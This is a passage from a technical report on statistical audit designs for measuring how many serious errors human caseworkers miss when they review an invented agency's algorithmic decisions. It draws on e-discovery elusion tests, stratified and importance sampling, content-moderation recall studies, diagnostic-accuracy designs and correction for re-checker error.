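Nearly all the cost of the two-pool design comes from checking accepted decisions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that an agency cannot avoid this cost without further assumptions. They study filters that select items from a large collection for later review, such as a keyword search that picks out sentences for people to label. Relevant items that the filter leaves out never reach the later stages. Their theorems concern how many of the left-out items an auditor must examine to show that few of them are relevant.

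Applying these theorems to caseworkers is an analogy, because the theorems are not about people who review an algorithm's decisions. A serious error corresponds to a relevant item, an override to selecting an item, and the accepted pile to what the filter left behind. The analogy meets two of the proofs' conditions, since the log shows which cases caseworkers selected and those selections were final before the audit began. The proofs also require re-checks that always give the right answer, which is harder to achieve.

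Their impossibility result is that labels from the selected items alone cannot put any useful limit on what the filter missed. Suppose two agencies have identical logs and identical re-check results for every override, but one has no serious errors among its accepted decisions and the other has a serious error in every one. An analyst who re-checks only overrides sees the same evidence at both agencies, and so must report the same upper limit on missed errors. To be right at least 95% of the time at the second agency, the analyst must report a limit of 980,000, the number of accepted decisions, at least 95% of the time. The analyst will therefore report 980,000 just as often at the first agency, where the true number is zero.

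We cannot infer from the re-checked overrides how many errors reviewers missed among the accepted decisions, because 600 caught errors are as compatible with 40 missed ones as with 4,000. Even the extreme case, in which every accepted decision is wrong, is ruled out only by our prior belief that it is false.

The other theorem concerns how many acceptances an audit has to include. Let the accepted pile hold *N*₀ cases, and suppose the agency wants to rule out *m* or more missed errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require two things of an audit. If there are *m* or more missed errors, it may wrongly declare that there are fewer with a probability of at most *δ*. If there are no missed errors at all, it must succeed in declaring that there are fewer than *m* with a probability of at least 1 − *β*. Any audit that meets both requirements must, when there are no missed errors, examine on average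 at least

(1 − *β* − *δ*) × *N*₀ / *m*

accepted cases. This holds even if the auditor re-checks every override as well, chooses each case in the light of earlier results and decides along the way when to stop.

The proof compares an accepted pile that has no errors with one that contains hidden errors. Let *T* be the number of accepted cases the auditor examines in the clean pile. Now suppose that *m* accepted cases, chosen at random, become serious errors and the auditor repeats the same audit. Each case examined in the clean pile has probability *m*/*N*₀ of being one of these errors, so the probability that at least one of them is an error is at most *mT*/*N*₀. If none is, the auditor sees the same results as before, makes the same choices and reaches the same verdict. The probability of a false all-clear is therefore at least (1 − *β*) minus *m*/*N*₀ times the average of *T*. The first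 requirement limits this probability to at most *δ*, and rearranging gives the bound.

Choosing cases adaptively doesn't help because every result is the same until the auditor finds an error, so earlier results can't guide the choice of the next case. An agency could re-check fewer cases only by assuming something about where missed errors can be.

Suppose the agency has caught 600 errors and wants to show that its capture rate is at least 90%. It must then rule out 67 or more missed errors. For *δ* = 5% and *β* = 20%, any valid audit must check at least about 11,000 acceptances on average when there are no missed errors. An audit that checks a simple random sample and passes only if it finds no errors needs about 42,900, at a cost of $5.1 million. This is about four times the theoretical minimum, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this factor does not grow with the size of the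 pile.

The simple audit is also very strict. If caseworkers missed 25 errors a year, their capture rate would be 96%, comfortably above the target. Yet about two-thirds of the time, a sample of 42,900 would contain at least one of those errors, and the agency would fail the audit despite meeting the standard. The theorem covers the favourable case in which reviewers miss no errors, and agencies whose reviewers do miss some will usually need larger samples.

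### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have struggled with the same measurement for years. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are relevant to the case, called responsive documents, from collections that can contain millions. In a common form of technology-assisted review, software scores the documents, and people read the highest-scoring ones and mark each as responsive or not. The software learns from their marks and updates the scores. The reviewers eventually stop, often when they are finding few responsive documents, and nobody reads the rest. Recall, the share of all responsive documents that the process finds, corresponds to the capture rate.

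In an elusion test, lawyers check a random sample of the documents that nobody read and estimate how many responsive documents are left among them. They calculate recall by dividing the number of documents that reviewers marked as responsive by the sum of that number and the estimate. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from the Association of Certified E-Discovery Specialists (ACEDS), explains that when responsive documents are rare, sampling the whole collection until it yields useful estimates becomes increasingly burdensome, and that elusion testing may involve less reading.

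The test assumes that the reviewers' own marks are correct. Douglas Forrest's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, illustrates the effect of this assumption with a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as non-responsive, and nobody has read the other four million. An elusion sample of 2,000 contains 40 responsive documents, which implies 80,000 among the four million. Recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

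Now suppose someone also re-checks 500 of the documents that reviewers marked responsive and 500 of those they marked non-responsive. In the first sample, 450 really are responsive, so the process found 225,000 responsive documents, not 250,000. In the second, 200 are responsive, which implies that reviewers read and rejected another 300,000. True recall is about 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The elusion test was accurate about the unread documents, but most of the missed documents were among those that reviewers had read.

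Real reviews show gaps of similar size. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, studied methods used during a document review in Irish litigation. By Forrest's account, they used 169,000 documents from a collection of more than 300 million. They compared recall estimates based only on elusion samples with estimates that also used re-checks of the documents people had read. The elusion-only and fuller estimates were, respectively, 94% and 65%, 91% and 55%, 89% and 69%, 67% and 42%, and 40% and 24%. Forrest quotes their explanation that an elusion test assumes reviewers correctly coded every document they marked as relevant, an assumption they called "pure fiction".

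Forrest also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the gap was 36 points, as wide as the largest of these. An elusion sample found no responsive documents among the discards, so the software reported 100% recall. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had treated each document, measured recall was 64%. Contract reviewers had marked responsive documents as non-responsive, and the software then learned from those wrong labels.

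Forrest works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests of what defendants hand over, but the arithmetic does not depend on his interests. Some courts have also accepted the argument. He reports that federal courts in litigation against Uber and in litigation over insulin prices rejected proposals to rely on elusion samples alone. They required samples from all three groups of documents, following a 2018 order in an antitrust case about broiler chickens.

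The invented agency could make the same mistake in two ways. It might sample the accepted decisions properly but count every override as a caught error. With 20,000 overrides and 400 missed errors, it would then report a capture rate of 98% instead of 60%. Or, if it sent only some decisions to caseworkers, it might sample only the decisions that no caseworker saw. It could then estimate how many errors the routing let through, but not how many errors caseworkers examined and accepted.

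The re-checks must also be independent of the original review. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, say that recall estimates are meaningful only under that condition, and propose mixing blinded assessments into the review as it runs. Forrest says that people who know every document they are checking was originally judged non-responsive may be inclined to agree. The agency can address this by hiding the caseworker's action and shuffling the re-checks of overrides and acceptances into a single queue.

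### Intervals when few missed errors turn up

The variance formula works tolerably well when the agency finds 25 missed errors, but agencies with smaller budgets will find far fewer. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it does not return. Recall is therefore 25%. An evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, so each relevant document in the unreturned sample stands for 1,000 in the collection. If exactly half of the returned sample is relevant, the estimate of recall is 100% when the evaluator finds no relevant documents in the unreturned sample, 50% with one, 33% with two and 25% with three. The average estimate over all possible samples is 31%, six points too high, because finding too few relevant documents in the unreturned sample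 raises the estimate more than finding too many lowers it.

A small study at the agency would behave the same way. Suppose the agency re-checks 2,000 overrides and 2,450 acceptances, at a cost of $534,000, and correctly estimates that caseworkers caught 600 errors. It will find one missed error on average, but about 37% of the time it will find none and estimate a capture rate of 100%. If it finds one, the estimate will be 60%, and if it finds two, 43%. The full two-pool design has an upward bias of only about 0.3 percentage points.

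Webber points out that when the people who ran a search also evaluate it and report only a single figure, they have a perverse incentive to take a smaller sample, because it lowers the risk of finding a missed document. An agency that publishes a capture rate without an interval gives its managers the same incentive.

Wald-type intervals work poorly for such lopsided results, as they do for a single rate, and Webber found that their chance of containing the true recall was often too low. He recommends a simulation instead. For each pool, the analyst starts with a fixed, fairly neutral prior and uses the sample to calculate the probability of each possible total number of relevant documents. The analyst then randomly draws many pairs of totals, one from each pool's distribution, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In Webber's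 tests, these intervals contained the true recall about as often as they should on average, though this does not guarantee 95% coverage in every situation.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a guarantee, at the price of a more cautious answer. Their two-pool recall certificate takes an exact lower limit on the number of relevant items found and an exact upper limit on the number missed, and combines them:

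recall ≥ lower limit on found / (lower limit on found + upper limit on missed)

If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, both are right at least 95% of the time, and so is the bound on recall calculated from them. In their example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor labels 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant sentences among those selected. The auditor also labels 300 of the excluded sentences and finds none relevant, which gives an upper limit of 853 among those excluded. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%.

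These figures would change considerably if the 300 sentences happened to include one or two relevant ones. One would raise the upper limit on missed sentences from 853 to 1,287 and lower the certified recall to about 79%. Two would raise the limit to 1,668 and lower the recall to about 75%.

For the agency, suppose the sample of 6,900 overrides contains 207 serious errors and the sample of 60,400 acceptances contains 25. The estimated capture rate is about 60%, with an approximate interval of 50% to 70%. The certificate guarantees a capture rate of at least about 47%. This bound is lower than the bottom of the interval mainly because its calculation assumes both samples were misleading in the same direction at once. The certificate covers only the review process that produced the year's decisions. If the agency retrained its caseworkers after seeing which errors they had missed, it would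 need a new sample to certify the result.

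## Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

The two-pool design costs so much because the agency must re-check about 2,450 accepted decisions for every missed error it finds. That figure assumes the agency knows nothing about where the misses are, but it may know something. For example, caseworkers may miss more errors in claims from people whose income changes every month, or where two databases give different addresses. The agency can then re-check more of these cases and fewer of the others. Statisticians use the term enrichment for choosing cases so that errors are more common in the sample than in the whole caseload.

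An enriched sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so the analyst has to correct for that. The correction works only if every case had some chance of being selected and the agency knows what that chance was.

### Risk bands and sampling weights

Suppose the agency gives every accepted decision a risk score, a number that tends to be higher where a caseworker has missed a serious error. The score could come from a statistical model trained on errors that earlier audits found. The agency groups the accepted decisions into bands, or strata, by score. It then sets a sampling rate for each band and re-checks a random sample of the band's cases at that rate.

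As in the two-pool design, each result has a sampling weight, so a missed error from a band that the agency samples at one in 40 counts as 40. In general, a case whose chance of selection is *π* has a weight of 1/*π*, and

estimated missed errors = sum of 1/*π* over the missed errors found

This is the inverse-probability estimator. A missed error enters the sample with probability *π* and counts as 1/*π* when it does, so on average it contributes *π* × 1/*π* = 1. The average estimate over many samples therefore equals the true number of misses. (The capture rate is a ratio, so it keeps the slight upward bias of the two-pool design.)

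This argument holds even if the score predicts errors poorly. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) makes the same point about using a classifier to sort online comments into bands. An inaccurate or unfair classifier makes the study less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because a person still judges every sampled comment.

### Dividing the re-checks among the bands

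Let a band contain *N* cases, a share *p* of them serious errors, and let the agency re-check *n* of them at a cost of *c* each. The variance of the estimated number of errors in the band is about *N*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. One more re-check reduces it by about *N*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*², so each extra dollar reduces it by that amount divided by *c*. If a dollar did more good in one band than in another, the agency could gain precision by moving money between them. In the best design it does equal good everywhere, which means that

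re-checks in a band are proportional to *N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)] / √*c*

Under the version of Neyman allocation that allows for unequal costs, the agency should sample more from a band that is large or error-prone and less from one that is expensive to re-check.

The capture rate depends on the relative error in each count, so overrides and acceptances need a common scale. Let *A* be *N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)] divided by the number of serious errors in the whole pool, which is 600 for overrides and 400 for acceptances. As in the two-pool design, a margin of 10 points limits the sum of the squared coefficients of variation to *K* = 0.0452. The cheapest allocation is then

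re-checks in a band = (*A* / √*c*) × (sum of *A*√*c* over all bands) / *K*

Suppose the riskiest 5% of acceptances hold 70% of the misses. That is 280 misses in 49,000 cases, or 1 in 175. The other 931,000 acceptances hold 120, or 1 in 7,758. With every re-check costing the same, the formula gives these numbers:

| | Cases | Serious errors | *A* | Re-checks | Errors found, on average | Sampling weight |
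|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overrides | 20,000 | 600 | 5.7 | 5,200 | 156 | 3.8 |
| Riskiest 5% of acceptances | 49,000 | 280 | 9.2 | 8,400 | 48 | 5.8 |
| Other acceptances | 931,000 | 120 | 26.4 | 24,200 | 3 | 38.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 41.3 | 37,800 | 207 | |

The agency needs about 37,800 re-checks, costing $4.5 million, compared with 67,000 re-checks and $8.1 million under the two-pool design. For this year's errors alone, it needs about 34,700. Roughly one in 182 sampled cases contains a serious error, compared with one in 1,000 across the caseload.

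The saving comes almost entirely from the unequal sampling rates. If the agency split the accepted pile into the same two bands but sampled both at equal rates, the variance of the missed-error count would fall by less than 1%. Bands sampled at equal rates help when error rates differ by tens of percentage points, but here the serious-error rate is below 1% even in the risky band.

If cases in the risky band are complicated, each re-check might take 8 hours instead of 2. Those re-checks would cost four times as much, so the formula would halve the band's sampling rate relative to other cases. The study would need about 5,200 re-checks in the risky band instead of 8,400, and 29,600 in the safe band instead of 24,200. It would cost $6.8 million, compared with $7.6 million for the same precision under the original allocation.

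### Three misses in 24,000 cases

Nearly two-thirds of the re-checks in this design are of low-risk acceptances. These re-checks cost $2.9 million and find about three missed errors, each of which represents about 39 missed errors in the caseload. Low-risk cases contain only 30% of the misses but account for about three-quarters of the variance in the estimated number of misses.

If the agency finds three misses in its sample from the low-risk band, the exact 95% limits on the total number of misses in that band run from about 24 to 338. Even if the agency knew everything else perfectly, the capture rate could be anywhere from 49% to 66%.

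The agency also has about a 4.4% chance of finding no errors in the low-risk sample. If that happens and the other two samples turn out exactly as expected, the analyst estimates 280 misses and a capture rate of 68%. The usual variance formula then assigns zero variance to the low-risk band and gives a margin of 7 points. The resulting interval, 61% to 75%, excludes the true rate of 60%.

A better score makes this problem worse. Suppose the riskiest 5% of acceptances held 95% of the misses, leaving 20 in the other 931,000 cases. The formula then gives about 16,400 re-checks, 6,500 of them in the low-risk band, at a cost of just under $2 million. About 87% of the time, the agency would find no misses in that band and would report a capture rate of 61%, very close to the truth.

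But its evidence for that figure would be weak. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 6,500 cases is compatible with up to about 430 misses in the band. Adding those to the 380 in the risky band would lower the capture rate to 43%. The agency would be relying on the score to conclude that the low-risk band has few misses, and the study would barely have tested that conclusion. Showing that the band holds no more than 100 misses would take about 27,900 re-checks with no misses found, more than the whole 16,400-case study. The theoretical minimum for auditing an accepted pile, described earlier, also applies to the low-risk band.

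In the other 13% of studies, the sample from the low-risk band would include at least one miss. A single miss there would represent 143 cases and lower the estimate to 53%.

If the score were useless, so that the riskiest 5% of cases held only 5% of the misses, the 37,800-case design would still give an estimate that is right on average. But its margin would be nearly 15 points instead of the planned 10, while the two-pool design would have given a margin of about 13 points with the same number of re-checks. The agency should plan for the score to predict misses less well than expected, and put more re-checks in the low-risk band than the formula gives.

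Whether a risk score is reliable depends on how errors get past caseworkers. The algorithm's confidence in its decision is an obvious basis for the score, but a wrong decision may well be scored as low risk if the algorithm was confident and the caseworker who accepted it also found it clear-cut. A score that uses information neither of them used, such as a later correction to a claimant's records, is more likely to find such errors.

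### Importance sampling

Sampling by band uses the score crudely, because every case in a band has the same chance of selection. Importance sampling gives each case a chance of selection that rises with its score, and again weights each result by the inverse of that chance. If the score were the true probability of a missed error, and that probability were small, the best chance of selection would be proportional to the square root of the score, so a case with four times the risk would be twice as likely to be sampled. This is Neyman's rule with a separate band for every level of risk.

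A very small chance of selection can give a case an extreme weight. Suppose a case looks almost certainly fine based on its score, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. If it is sampled and is in fact a missed error, it counts as 10,000 missed errors, and the agency would estimate a capture rate of about 5%. Nearly all samples would leave the case out, making the estimated capture rate slightly too high. The estimated number of misses would still be right on average, but any single study could be badly wrong.

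Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. They divide the cases into bands, use importance sampling to draw a sample from each band in proportion to its size, and then combine the weighted results. The bands guarantee that every part of the caseload contributes, whatever its scores.

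The two researchers, who work at Amazon, tested this on six datasets whose right answers they already knew. In each, they estimated a classification model's error rate, repeating the sampling 250 to 1,000 times. They measured a method's gain by dividing the mean squared error of random sampling by that of the method. A gain of 6 means a random sample would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

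| Dataset | Cases | Model's error rate | Labels | Bands only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary data | 342,035 | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 342,035 | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 285 | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
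| Digits (a smaller handwriting set) | 899 | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The proprietary dataset is closest to the agency's situation. A random sample of 500 cases would contain about two errors. The combined method did as well with 500 labels as a random sample would with about 3,160. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly better, though the difference is well within the simulation error.

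Some methods did no better than random sampling, or did worse. Bands based on the predicted digit didn't help on MNIST. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide to where the model was wrong. Adding bands more than made up for this, but on the Digits data it reduced the gain from 3.44 to 2.20. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove why this can happen. Bands remove the variance due to differences between them, but when each band is sampled in proportion to its size, the score can't be used to move re-checks to riskier bands. The combined method beats importance sampling only when the reduction in variance outweighs that loss.

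They sample in proportion to size because Neyman allocation requires knowing the error rate in each band, and learning those rates would take many labels. The agency has the same problem, because it can't know that its riskiest 5% of acceptances hold 70% of the misses until it has found a good number of them.

The agency should not expect a sixfold gain. The table shows representative settings from a larger grid, but an agency must choose its settings before it has any results. The experiments also estimated only a single error rate, while a capture rate requires two uncertain counts, one of which is the number of errors that a reviewer has already looked at and accepted.

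Adaptive importance sampling is meant to correct for a poor score by using the study's results as they come in. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2021) describes a method that selects cases in batches and updates the selection probabilities after each batch. It did as well as or better than the other methods on all but one of seven test problems. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's experiments on MNIST, an adaptive method raised the gain from 8.97 to 10.31 with 100 labels and from 9.27 to 12.82 with 1,400. But a batch without errors provides little information for the update, and in the agency's low-risk band, a batch of 1,000 re-checks would contain no misses about 88% of the time.

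### Measuring missed content on social media

Online platforms face a similar problem on a larger scale. A moderation system removes some rule-breaking posts, and those it misses are scattered among millions of harmless ones. Removed posts correspond to overrides, and visible posts correspond to accepted cases.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read this as requiring precision, the share of removed posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removes. To show why, they apply a simple keyword filter to 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones.

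One proposed way to keep the cost of measuring a filter's recall reasonable is to sample the comments it leaves visible according to risk. A language model scores these comments, and the analyst divides them into bands of equal size. People label a small pilot sample from each band, and the results determine how to allocate the remaining labels. On the news comments, where 4.1% of those left visible were toxic, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

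They also tried it on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, with eight bands and a pilot of 50 comments in each. The expected reduction in labels ranged from 15% to 42%. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These recall estimates are upper limits, because the researchers had no complete record of removed comments and assumed that every removal was correct. Moderators in the legal advice forum also removed many off-topic comments, so true recall there could be much lower.

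The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. In the legal advice forum, the estimate that 1.5% of visible comments were personal attacks is based on six comments out of 400. Wei and colleagues give it a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points. Based on their own figure for how much the bands save, it should be about one point. The larger margin would widen the interval for recall from 81–86% to about 76–94%, before allowing for wrong removals.

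A pilot of this size would be of little use to the agency. Re-checking 50 cases from each of its two accepted bands would find no misses at all about three times in four. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct case to every band, so that none goes unsampled. If the pilot found no misses, both bands would therefore appear to have an error rate of 1 in 52, and the formula would sample them at the same rate, which would remove the benefit of the score.

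Pinterest has used a form of importance sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which an item's chance of selection increases with its views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. Items without a score get a typical one, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. When the safety models change, the team runs the new and old scores side by side, a check that an agency could also use. The estimates should agree within sampling error, and only the width of the intervals should differ.

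In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. The number of labels the company needed did not necessarily fall by the same factors. At the invented agency, the sample of acceptances in the 37,800-case design contains missed errors at nearly four times the rate of the accepted pile. But it is only as precise as a random sample about 1.9 times its size, because the few misses from the low-risk band carry large weights. Dobi and colleagues also report that when violations are very rare, a few items with high weights can move the day's estimate considerably.

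The system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of these policy areas, which is affordable because an AI model does most of the labelling. At the agency's price of $120 a re-check, 10,000 labels a day would cost $1.2 million a day.

### Designs from diagnostic research

Medical researchers have developed several designs for testing diagnostic methods on rare diseases. *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, by Holtman, Berger and colleagues, reviews six of them and recommends choosing based on whether the test under study or the reference standard that establishes the truth is the greater burden. The agency's caseworkers have already done their reviews, so the agency needs a design that reduces the number of re-checks, which serve as its reference standard.

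The two-phase design samples more heavily where errors are likely. Everyone takes the test, and the researchers apply the reference standard to all who test positive and to a random sample of those who test negative. The two-pool design is a variant that samples the positives too. Re-checking all 20,000 overrides would raise the agency's total from 37,800 to about 49,200 for the same margin.

The review by Holtman and colleagues also covers sampling by risk band, under the name stratification design. They warn that it leaves few cases of disease in the low-risk group, so researchers can't tell whether the test works equally well there. They add that tests are sometimes more sensitive where the disease is more likely. The weights account for such a difference, so the overall capture rate remains a fair estimate. But with only three misses from the low-risk band, the agency could not tell whether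 caseworkers do better or worse on cases that look routine.

In a nested case-control design, researchers establish which patients in a whole group have the disease, then test all of those who do and only a sample of those who don't. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tried it on 1,295 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, of whom 289 had it. They repeatedly drew 289 of the 1,006 patients without the disease and gave each a weight of 3.48. In the weighted samples, about 30% of patients with an abnormal blood test had thrombosis, as in the full group. Without weights, the figure would have been 60%. The design reduces the number of tests, but the agency would first have to re-check all million decisions.

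Sometimes both steps are a burden. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, a paper on a prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease, suggests that researchers may need to combine the two-phase and nested case-control designs. It also suggests using newborn screening as a stand-in for invasive prenatal diagnosis. An agency that routinely checks every claim later could use those checks in the same way.

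Another design in Holtman and colleagues' review would help the agency compare two review procedures. Every patient takes both tests, but only those who test positive on at least one undergo the reference standard. The comparison of two procedures described earlier required re-checking all 150,000 cases. If each procedure overrides 2% of those cases, the agency needs to re-check only the 3,000 to 6,000 that at least one procedure overrides. This reduces the cost of re-checks from $18 million to between $360,000 and $720,000, though the agency must also pay for a second review of all 150,000 cases.

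This works because an error that both procedures miss doesn't help show which one catches more. But the agency learns only the ratio between the two capture rates. If the new procedure catches seven errors for every six the old one catches, the rates could be 70% and 60%, or 7% and 6%.

The cheapest design is the two-gate case-control study, in which researchers recruit people known to have the disease from one source and people known not to have it from another. The agency could take 200 serious errors from its appeal files, mix them with ordinary correct decisions, and see how many its caseworkers catch. But errors that have already been found are probably easier to spot than those that have not. Holtman and colleagues report that such studies overestimate a test's diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of its accuracy, by a factor of five on average. If that overestimate came entirely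 from inflated odds of catching an error, a true capture rate of 60% would appear to be 88%.

Tai and colleagues' evaluation of a 22-target respiratory test shows how to use such material without distorting the main result. To cover rare infections, the team added 240 frozen specimens, chosen for their past test results, and 200 specimens it prepared by adding one of four rare organisms to negative specimens. The new test detected the added organism in all 200. But many of these were portions of the same mixture, and a few laboratory strains can't represent all those in circulation.

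Results from the frozen specimens sometimes differed from those of ordinary patients. The new test agreed with the comparison test on all 79 patients positive for human metapneumovirus, but on only two of four frozen specimens. If the team had pooled the three sets instead of reporting them separately, its evidence on the bacterium *Chlamydia pneumoniae* would have been 55 positive specimens, 50 of them made in a laboratory.

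### Samples of only high-risk cases or complaints

Re-checking only the riskiest cases is a good way for an agency with little money to find and correct errors, but it can't give the capture rate. Low-risk cases then have no chance of selection, so their weight, which is one divided by the probability of selection, is undefined.

Suppose the agency also scores its overrides and finds that 540 of the 600 caught errors are in high-risk cases. Caseworkers have then caught 540 errors and missed 280 in high-risk cases, a catch rate of 66%. In low-risk cases they have caught 60 and missed 120, a rate of 33%. A study of high-risk cases alone would give 66% instead of the overall rate of 60%. If only 280 of the caught errors were in high-risk cases, the same study would give 50%. The agency could not tell from the high-risk sample alone whether its figure was too high or too low, or by how much.

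Complaints are a worse basis for an estimate because nobody knows each person's chance of complaining. Biesheuvel and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that pick patients from routine medical records. Doctors order further tests for only some patients, so researchers can't tell what larger group the tested patients represent or what weights to give them.

A sample of complaints also contains almost no caught errors, since people have little to complain about once a caseworker has corrected the decision. As explained earlier, complaints don't represent the missed errors fairly either. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violations on Pinterest and confirmed user reports, and they note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

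Wei and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act leaves platforms free to choose which content their accuracy figures cover. A platform could report recall for all visible content or only for content that users have flagged. The figure for flagged content may matter legally, because platforms have to act on users' flags, but it excludes posts that nobody flagged.

The agency can still use complaints in a sound study by putting them in a band of their own and re-checking every one, so that each error found there has a weight of one. It still needs a random sample from the rest of the accepted pile, where most of the missed errors are likely to be.

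## Deciding which cases were really errors

Every design so far assumes that the re-check is right. But human re-checkers also make mistakes, and when serious errors are rare, even a very low rate of mistakes can ruin the estimate.

### False alarms in a large pile of sound cases

Suppose re-checkers never overlook a serious error but wrongly declare one in just 0.5% of sound cases. The accepted cases include 979,600 sound ones, so re-checking them all would add about 4,900 false misses to the 400 real ones. The overrides include only 19,400 sound cases, so re-checking them would add 97 false catches to the 600 real ones. The measured capture rate would be 697 / (697 + 5,298), or about 12%, when the true rate is 60%.

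A sample has the same problem. The 60,400 acceptances in the two-pool design would yield about 25 real misses and 302 false ones.

| False alarms among sound cases | False misses in the accepted pile | Measured capture rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 55% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 490 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 31% |
| 1 in 200 | 4,898 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,796 | 7% |

As re-checkers mistake more sound cases for errors, the measured catch rate falls towards 2%, the share of cases that caseworkers override. To keep the distortion below one percentage point, re-checkers would have to raise fewer than one such false alarm in about 57,000 sound cases.

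Overlooking real errors distorts the measured capture rate less. If re-checkers overlook a tenth of the serious errors in both pools, they count 540 caught and 360 missed, and the measured rate is still 60%. But the errors that caseworkers missed are probably harder to see. If re-checkers recognise 95% of the caught errors and only 80% of the missed ones, the measured rate rises to 64%.

Published studies of expert judgement suggest that a false-alarm rate as low as one in 57,000 is unlikely. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, experts judged whether patients' deaths had been preventable. The reliability of a single judgement (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases) was 0.27 in the British data and 0.22 to 0.23 in the American data. At a reliability of 0.25, the standard formula for averaging independent ratings implies that reaching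 0.8 would take 12 reviewers per case. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports that estimates of the share of hospital deaths that are preventable range from 6% to 27%. Differences in judgement may account for some of that spread.

Reviewers judge cases more consistently when the question is plainer. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a hospital committee that reviewed the same records twice. Agreement between the two reviews was good on whether treatment had harmed the patient, but only fair on whether the harm was preventable. The agency should therefore define a serious error by facts that a re-checker can look up, such as the amount and duration of a wrongly refused benefit. The committee also found more harm in the second review, so it had missed some in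 the first.

In a legal document review exercise reported by OrcaTec (2009), a legal-search company, the lawyer in charge overturned nearly 6% of the volunteers' assessments of 13,339 documents. Teams competing in the exercise had appealed 966 of the assessments, and the lawyer agreed with about 80% of the appeals. The teams chose what to appeal, so there may have been further mistakes that nobody contested.

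### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the agency knows how often its re-checkers err, it can correct for their mistakes. Two rates describe them: sensitivity, the share of serious errors they recognise, and specificity, the share of sound cases they correctly call sound. Write these as *α* and *β*, and let *p* be the true share of serious errors in a pool. The share that re-checkers declare to be serious errors is then

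*q* = *αp* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *p*)

where the first term is the real errors they recognise and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (*q* + *β* − 1) / (*α* + *β* − 1)

Re-checkers with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 99.5% would label 5,298 of the 980,000 cases in the accepted pile as errors, or 0.541%. Subtracting the 0.5% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.995 gives 0.041%, or 400 cases.

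The correction subtracts one number from another of nearly the same size, so a small change in the assumed false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimate. If the agency believed the rate was 0.52% instead of 0.50%, it would estimate 203 misses and a capture rate of 75%. At 0.48%, it would estimate 597 misses and a capture rate of 50%. At 0.55%, it would estimate minus 93 misses, which is impossible.

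Measuring the re-checkers' false-alarm rate precisely enough is impractical. If the agency tested them on 2,000 cases already known to be sound, uncertainty about that rate alone would leave a standard error of about 1,500 misses. Reducing it to 80 misses, about what the two-pool design allows for sampling error, would take some 746,000 such cases.

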